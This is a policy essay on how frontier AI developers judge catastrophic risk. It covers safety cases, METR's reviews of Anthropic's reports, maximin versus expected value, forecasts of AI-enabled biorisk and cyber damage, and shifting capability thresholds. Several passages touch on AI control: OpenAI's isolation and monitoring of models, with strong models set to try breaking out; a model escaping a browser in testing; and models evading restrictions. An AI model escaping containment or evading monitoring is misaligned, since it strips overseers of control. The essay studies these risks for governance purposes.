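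The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The evidence it needs depends on the stage. During training, when it knows less about how a model behaves, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of that isolation. Once a model has wider access, its alignment matters more. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards.

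OpenAI has thus added arguments to its tiers, as Google DeepMind did by requiring a safety case at its critical levels.

### Who decides whether an argument is strong?

The obvious objection is that each company judges its own argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

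OpenAI recommends that several senior managers review each safety case and that each have a veto. Reviewers would include a research leader, a head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The quality of a training run's safety case would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run. Several vetoes are safer than one, but all the reviewers would work for the company.

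Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic relies on flexible arguments and can change the policy whenever it likes. Companies with tiers also judge themselves. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, decide whether a model is safe enough to release. But if a company has promised a particular safeguard at a particular level, outsiders can check whether it is there, which is much easier than checking whether an argument is "strong".

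Outside reviewers can make up for some of this. In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's August report by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

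Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

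This is a mixed result for the argument approach. Because Anthropic had set out its reasons, the reviewers could accept its conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. A rating of "low" alone would have hidden that disagreement, which matters because limited ability stops being a valid reason as models improve. But the reviewers could only give an opinion, because Anthropic's policy does not require it to hold back a model when a reviewer finds the argument weak.

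Reviews can at least accompany revisions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the company to update the public text to resemble the later version. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's assessment of automated research.

### When the evidence is secret

METR returned to the subject of automated research in November with much better access, including non-public data and interviews with staff. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

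Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has less reason to be lenient, but it does not replace open evidence.

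The dispute over this threshold also shows a circularity in Anthropic's rules. A full external review becomes compulsory only if the company has heavily redacted its report and itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. METR estimated that the rate of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold "has already been crossed". McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stands on the threshold.

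Anthropic agrees that self-assessment is not the best arrangement. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate, probably through national regulation.

OpenAI has proposed that the industry agree on the points at which developers must show their evidence. On November 30 it called for common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Companies would still write their own arguments, but they would no longer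 decide individually when to present them.

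## Should likelihood count, and can it be estimated?

Most frameworks and laws depend at some point on a judgement of likelihood, through words such as "plausible" and "foreseeable". People may object to this because they think a developer should guard against some disasters even when it knows they are very unlikely. Or they may accept that likelihood matters but doubt that anyone can estimate it for AI.

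### Expected value, maximin and precaution

Someone who maximizes expected value multiplies each benefit and harm by its probability and picks the option with the best total. If a disaster becomes half as likely, preventing it is worth half as much.

A person who follows maximin ignores probability and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads either to winning $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to winning $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, because a slap on the wrist is less bad than being shot. But if the chance of being shot were 1 in 10 million, and B almost always ended in the slap, many people would choose A.

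The precautionary principle is less exact. The Rio Declaration of 1992, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, asks states to act against threats of serious or irreversible damage before they have scientific certainty, but this does not specify how much to spend or when to stop. Gardiner tried to make the principle precise by specifying when maximin is the right rule. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to him, argues that no single rule can capture what people mean by precaution.

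### When a developer could ignore likelihood

Gardiner took his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. A person should follow maximin when all three hold:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The person cares little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
- The worst outcome is unacceptable.

Economists call the first condition Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from ordinary risk, where people know the odds.

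An engineered pandemic clearly meets Gardiner's third condition and arguably meets the first. Whether AI meets the second depends on the safeguard. A company gives up little by encrypting saved copies of its models, so it has no good reason to wait for a probability estimate first. It gives up much more by never releasing a model. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a list of mandatory safeguards that sacrifice little, but they give much less support to preventing certain outcomes regardless of what is lost.

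Sunstein points out that maximin is almost trivial when precaution is nearly free, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. For harder cases, he suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives and how much people lose by avoiding it, which a regulator can do without knowing any probabilities. In one of his examples, a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require banning it, which seems foolish if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss. A ban would be much easier to defend if the worst case were a pandemic.

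Maximin has a more serious problem when budgets are limited, because a society that follows it may spend everything on a single potential catastrophe and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) imagines a society that faces many hazards with an unknown chance of catastrophe, and just as many that would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. He calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he allows four exceptions. One is when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but then ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend eliminating them anyway.

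Sunstein also defends maximin against the common criticism that it suits only people who are infinitely risk-averse. Such people would know the odds and disregard them, but under Knightian uncertainty there are no odds to disregard. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* similarly distinguishes people who focus on the worst case because they don't know the probabilities from those who do so because they give bad outcomes extra weight. Better forecasts of AI risk should change the minds of the first group but not necessarily the second.

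### Which catastrophes are credible?

Anyone can imagine a way for any decision to lead to catastrophe. A terrorist might use a newly released model to make a virus, but withholding the model might prevent a biologist from stopping a natural pandemic. A developer that had to avoid every conceivable catastrophe could neither release the model nor withhold it. Sunstein concludes in *The Paralyzing Principle* that universal precaution would forbid every step, "including no step at all".

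Defenders of precaution reply that only credible scenarios count, so a developer could prepare for an AI-designed virus without also preparing for a chatbot that provokes an alien invasion. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster lists several names for this credibility condition, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Gardiner's restriction to "realistic outcomes".

This answers the objection, but it brings likelihood back in. Dismissing a scenario as unrealistic means judging that its probability is tiny, and as Sunstein notes, someone who can do that can assign some probabilities.

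The judgement is easier than a full estimate, because the developer has to decide only whether a scenario's likelihood is above some minimum. But somebody has to choose that minimum. Almost every danger in the companies' frameworks would probably qualify at 1 in a billion per year, but even an engineered pandemic might not qualify at 1 in 100 per year.

Nuclear engineers set likelihood aside once their list of design basis accidents is complete. Doing the same is a reasonable shortcut for an AI developer if nobody knows how likely the listed scenarios are, or if knowing would not change what the developer does.

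### When the ranking depends on an unknown number

An invented example shows when it would. Suppose a developer has enough staff to prevent only one of two scenarios. Scenario A would kill 1,000,000 people and has a yearly chance between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. Scenario B would kill 500 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 10.

| True yearly chance of A | Expected deaths a year from A | Expected deaths a year from B | Larger expected toll |
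|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50 | B |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | A |

Under maximin, the developer always works on A, but under expected value it should do so only if the chance is above 1 in 20,000, and the developer doesn't know whether the chance is that high.

The developer might take a best guess from the middle of the range, such as 1 in 32,000, which is about the same factor above the bottom as below the top. At that probability, A has an expected toll of 32 deaths, so B comes first. However, a single guess leaves out the possibility that the true probability is near the top, where the expected toll is much higher. If the developer instead considers each tenfold step in the range equally plausible, the average toll from A is about 145 deaths. If it considers every probability in the range equally plausible, the average is about 500. Sunstein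 calls this last kind of assumption arbitrary, with some justification. But both averages put A first, so a developer that follows expected value can still prioritize a remote catastrophe because it is unsure how remote the catastrophe is.

The developer can often avoid the problem because it can afford to deal with both scenarios. Suppose society will spend $8 million to prevent one death. Preventing A is then worth $8 million a year at the bottom of the range and $8 billion at the top. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year is worthwhile anywhere in the range, while one that costs $1 billion is worthwhile only if the chance of A is above 1 in 8,000. Sunstein recommends this method, called breakeven analysis, when people know the range but not the odds within it. The argument about likelihood matters most for expensive measures, such as withholding a useful model.

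### Asking forecasters about an epidemic

An expert can always be pressed for a probability, but estimates of AI risk need to be good enough to act on. Sunstein borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, who said that a political scientist could be made to give the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the answer.

The largest survey on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how various AI abilities would change that chance.

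The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The expected toll would then rise from at least 300 deaths a year to at least 1,500.

The experts also thought safeguards would greatly lower the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models' weights private and made their safeguards harder to get around, and companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. A developer may find this comparison more useful than the absolute figures because it concerns measures that developers and governments can take.

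Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had AI models from mid-2025, including some without biological safeguards.

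The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people with AI and five without, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Virologists made the worst predictions, with a median of 40% for the group with AI, and superforecasters the best, with 16%. Models have improved so much since then that the trial is little guide to the uplift they provide now, but it does show that expertise in virology does not make someone good at predicting what novices can do with AI.

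Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its practical help, so moving all their forecasts up or down would not correct them. The forecasters also disagreed enormously. Parry and colleagues asked about an outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. For an outbreak that killed exactly 100,000 people, 0.005% and 1% would mean 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Real forecasts can therefore differ by almost as much as the invented range for scenario A.

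The later group's median estimate of 0.3% is also puzzling, because AI had already matched the virologists by then, and participants in the earlier survey had said that this would raise the risk to about 1.5%. The groups were different, but the gap suggests that many forecasters did not see the test result as much of a warning.

After learning the results of the trial, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then, so they may have been following the group as well as the evidence.

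*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, estimates the risk with a model. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers arrived at similar medians, but all were highly uncertain.

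### Modelling cyberattacks step by step

The risk from cyberattacks should be easier to estimate because attacks are frequent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per success. These estimates first assume a world without useful AI. The paper then estimates how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task in a standard test of hacking ability. A computer repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the total yearly damage.

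This takes a lot of expert time. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required up to 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. But on the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities of success and differed mainly on quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. If four estimates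 are each a third of the true value, the result is 1/81 of what it should be.

Some answers did not make sense. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI system, and one human expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the same expert's estimate for attackers without it. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

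The human experts' average estimate of the damage was also higher than the middle half of the possible values, so a minority of very high values largely determined it. The method handles such extreme losses poorly because it does not model them separately. It also assumes that attackers can use all of a model's abilities and that defenders do not adapt. Both assumptions could make the estimates too high.

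Murray and colleagues argue that publishing every step at least lets experts see exactly where they disagree. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, a critic suggests instead asking experts directly whether an attacker with a particular model would succeed. The risk modellers acknowledge that some experts consider the test tasks irrelevant to the attacks, and they are working to add more realistic evidence. They also agree that loss of control is very different from the nuclear accidents that engineers developed such methods to assess. None of these surveys and models estimates the chance of losing control of an AI system, although that danger is on most of the lists.

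To set a limit on how much AI may increase cybercrime, a developer needs a good estimate of cybercrime's current cost as well as of the increase. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, also from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raises the question of whether a developer should act when AI increases cybercrime by 10% or by some other amount. A 10% rise would add $20 billion a year if cybercrime now costs $200 billion a year, but $100 billion if it costs $1 trillion.

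### Letting estimates inform a decision

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a compromise. A company or, preferably, a regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Researchers would then model how AI could cause harm to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and that level would become the capability threshold. Day to day, the company would still mainly test its models' abilities.

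This would make capability thresholds less arbitrary. A company could set its thresholds for biology and cybersecurity at about the same level of expected harm, and would find it harder to declare a risk acceptable after taking it. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies may set thresholds that are too strict if they consider only whether a capability could cause great harm, and not how likely that harm is.

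Koessler and colleagues still don't want risk estimates to decide alone, because AI has so little track record and neither companies nor governments have all the relevant information. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to choose assumptions that produce a low estimate. They therefore suggest that exceeding the limit could oblige a company to inform its board or a regulator, or to carry out further tests, without automatically stopping the model.

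Many other industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Supporters of fixed lists get a level of danger that no saving can justify, and their critics get a rule that takes account of cost below that level. Applying these limits still depends on estimates of risk.

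Estimates too rough to rank two dangers may still be good enough for such limits. British safety officials treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and 1 in 1,000,000 as acceptable, for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. The forecasters' median of 0.3%, for an outbreak that would typically be at least 100 times deadlier, is 30 times the unacceptable level. The more optimistic figure of 0.005% is still 50 times the acceptable level. These forecasts cover the whole world and include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so they do not measure the risk from any one company's model. There is also no agreed limit to copy, since Swiss officials have set limits 100,000 times stricter for similar accidents in fixed installations and tunnels.

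### What would settle the disagreement

Waiting for a catastrophe is a very bad way to test a forecast, and a few years without one provide little evidence. If the true chance of a huge human-caused epidemic is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance that none will occur in a decade, compared with 97% if the true chance is 0.3% a year. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore barely help to choose between the two figures.

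Researchers can learn more from events that happen sooner. They could repeat the Active Site trial with current models, and forecasters have already said how the results would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. For cyberattacks, researchers could compare each year's predicted damage with the actual damage if victims reported more of their losses. Separate teams could also model the same attack independently. Their estimates would not have to agree exactly. In the invented example, evidence that the chance of scenario A was above 1 in 20,000 would be enough to put it first.

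An equivalent for loss of control is much harder to identify. Researchers can count smaller failures, such as models that get around their restrictions, but they don't know how often such failures would lead to a catastrophe. Decisions about that danger will probably still depend on judging what is credible.

Better estimates would not settle how much extra weight an irreversible disaster deserves, which is a matter of principle. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide this. Two people could at least find out how far apart they are by asking whether each would spend $1 billion a year to remove a 1 in a billion yearly chance of a million deaths. At $8 million per life, expected value justifies spending only $8,000 a year. Anyone who refuses to spend the billion accepts that likelihood counts, and disagrees with the other side only about how much.

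## What to do when nobody can tell whether a threshold has been crossed

Before a developer estimates how likely a catastrophe is, it has to decide whether its model could help cause one. Risk tiers and fixed lists both depend on that judgement. Since 2025, Anthropic has responded very differently to two dangers, biological weapons and automated AI research, where its models might have crossed a threshold and no test could settle whether they had.

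### Stricter safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it was using for the first time. Anthropic's policy called for those safeguards if a model could significantly help somebody with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Time that somebody could try to make something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

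Anthropic acted because its rules required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If they could not, the company treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, even though nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the same rule, Anthropic did not have to apply the next level, ASL-4, because its staff could still rule out that Opus 4 needed it.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later when it rated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

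When OpenAI had the same doubt about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, it concluded within weeks that the model was Critical, because testers could watch Astra break out of a web browser. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a pandemic virus takes longer, because asking someone to try would be unethical and a study with a harmless substitute takes months.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

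Anthropic supported one such study to get better evidence. It did not name the study, which may well have been Active Site's trial with novices in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped pay for that trial, and the researchers thank staff from Anthropic and several of its rivals.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. The researchers gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

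The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The models included the Opus 4 series, so the trial tested the kind of model Anthropic had been unsure about in May.

The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core tasks.

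| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who stayed for the whole study | 79.7% | 62.5% |

There were so few successes that the first row is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

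The partial results favour AI more. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step, and people with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned from the start. Still, a modest benefit looks most plausible and a very large one unlikely.

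That doesn't show that Anthropic's precautions were unnecessary. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose the problem. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, which an experienced biologist might notice but a novice may not. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and split the project into separate tasks, so real attackers would have more to do.

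*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes an experiment in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI helped them substantially. A developer that relied on this experiment would have more reason to think its model had crossed the threshold than one that relied on the laboratory trial.

The laboratory results also came too late for Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 in May 2025, since Active Site didn't publish them until February 2026. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

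The organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quick tests are informative. A company might then release a model, learn from the next trial that its safeguards are too weak, and tighten them. The organiser considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a company that has published its model's weights cannot tighten the safeguards later, so it would need the trial results before release.

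### Neither low risk nor high risk

When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described its position on biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. By the time slower studies were complete, more powerful models were available.

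A developer may be unable to show that a risk is low and still be far from showing that it is high. Suppose it calls the risk low if the chance that its model has crossed the threshold is below 1%, and high if that chance is above 90%. Any figure in between supports neither claim. The developer's models could stay in that range for years while they improve.

Anthropic can manage this uncertainty within the company. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost and has kept them. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and it concedes that its own uncertainty made for a weak case. A precautionary rule can therefore protect one company's models without reducing the same danger elsewhere.

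Precaution also becomes harder as the safeguards get more demanding. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the strongest level of security, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, is "currently not possible". A company that had to reach that level whenever it was in doubt might have to stop developing models. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for no longer promising to adopt such safeguards even if its rivals don't.

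The problem has since come up again with Anthropic's second biology threshold, which concerns new weapons made by well-funded teams. In November 2026, expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on a test project. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. No team's plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

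Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but wants to know what score would have changed the company's mind. If a developer doesn't set that score in advance, it can treat every model as a small step beyond the last one and never conclude that the threshold has been crossed.

### Four attempts to define automated research

Anthropic had similar trouble with automated AI research. Until February 2026, its first threshold for this danger was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming hard and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

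METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold. This was a sensible precaution, since a model that had crossed the threshold would have required a similar analysis.

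The new policy later that month based the threshold on the overall speed of AI progress instead of on an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then reworded the threshold twice.

| Version | When Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | A full rewrite of the policy, after preset levels had proved more ambiguous than expected |
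| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | Readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling each researcher's productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, except that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much | AI might only be making up for a slowdown that has other causes |

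The April change matters because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on things like computing power. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could produce, though others at METR disagree. If Kwa is right, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but might still have been below it on the reading the company chose.

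Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools kept it at the old pace. Anthropic would have crossed the April threshold, because progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but not the July one, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace is a reason to expect progress to continue at that rate. This is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to cross. The July version also requires further acceleration to be likely, whereas the April version required only that it be possible.

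The main difficulty with all three wordings is that somebody has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, because nobody can observe it.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still judged that it had not crossed the threshold. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before, and ai.rud.is adds that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. In November, Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 did not double the rate of progress. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled. He also cited an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28, for which 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave two or more.

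One day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all, in an updated filing for its stock market listing that Mowshowitz quotes. Months of measurement had not settled the question, and Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold's wording allowed this because, since April, it had covered progress that the company either observes or expects.

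In biology, Anthropic had acted as soon as it could not rule out a crossing. If it had applied the same standard to automated research, it would probably have declared a crossing earlier, since a range of 1.62 to 2.28 does not rule out two. The evidence was no worse than in biology, but the automated-research threshold required much more demanding safeguards, and companies have reasons not to declare such a crossing.

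### Acting before the answer is clear

A developer can prepare for this kind of doubt by leaving a safety margin. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to leave one that allows for the possibility that the model may improve after the tests, that the testers may fail to bring out everything it can do, and that the safeguards may not work as well as the company thinks. The code doesn't say how big the margin should be, and Anthropic's experience suggests that deciding the size is the hard part.

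Anthropic's first policy required tests that would detect danger early, when a model had about one-sixth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) at which it would become dangerous. Anthropic dropped this buffer requirement in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how large a buffer it needed. For one danger, its tests had not been set up to establish the buffer. A buffer also doesn't help when a test is saturated. A model that gets every question right could be just above the dangerous level or far above it, and lowering the pass mark from 80% to 65% makes no difference.

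Early warnings are easier to use. Google DeepMind has tested models against alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the corresponding critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but sped up its work on safeguards because a later version might.

A false alarm at this stage does little harm, since the company only does more testing and prepares its safeguards sooner. Anthropic made a similar change in 2024, when it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt into a checkpoint. Reaching it led to more tests and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. An early warning only gives the developer more time, and the developer still has to decide later whether the model has crossed the real threshold.

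A company could require safeguards unless it can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. This standard suits irreversible harms, because doubt leads to more protection. But it becomes less selective as models improve. Once every new model passes the quick tests for dangerous capabilities, the company can't rule out a crossing for any of them, so all of them need the stricter safeguards.

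Finally, a developer can build safeguards before a test shows they are needed. The trial organiser who wrote for METR recommends this because filters for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using the filters early also gives a company time to find their faults and make them block fewer legitimate questions.

### What one test result is worth

An invented example shows how much these rules differ. Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance its new model has crossed a biology threshold. The test catches 90% of models that have crossed it and clears 80% of those that haven't.

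Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have crossed the threshold and 800 would not. The test would correctly flag 180 of the 200 and wrongly flag 160 of the 800. Of the 340 flagged models, 180 (about 53%) would have crossed the threshold, as would 20 (about 3%) of the 660 that were not flagged.

So even after a positive result from a test that sounds quite accurate, the probability that the threshold has been crossed is close to 50%. Neither a positive nor a negative result would show low risk or high risk under the 1% and 90% standards above.

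The table compares what the developer would do under different rules. The tier rule here counts a model as having crossed the threshold if the probability that it has is above 50%, and the rule-out standard requires safeguards unless that probability is below 1%.

| Rule | After a positive result (53%) | After a negative result (3%) | Dangerous models left without safeguards | Safe models given needless safeguards |
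|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier rule | Safeguards | None | 20 | 160 |
| Rule-out standard of 1% | Safeguards | Safeguards, unless more evidence clears the model | 0 | 800 |
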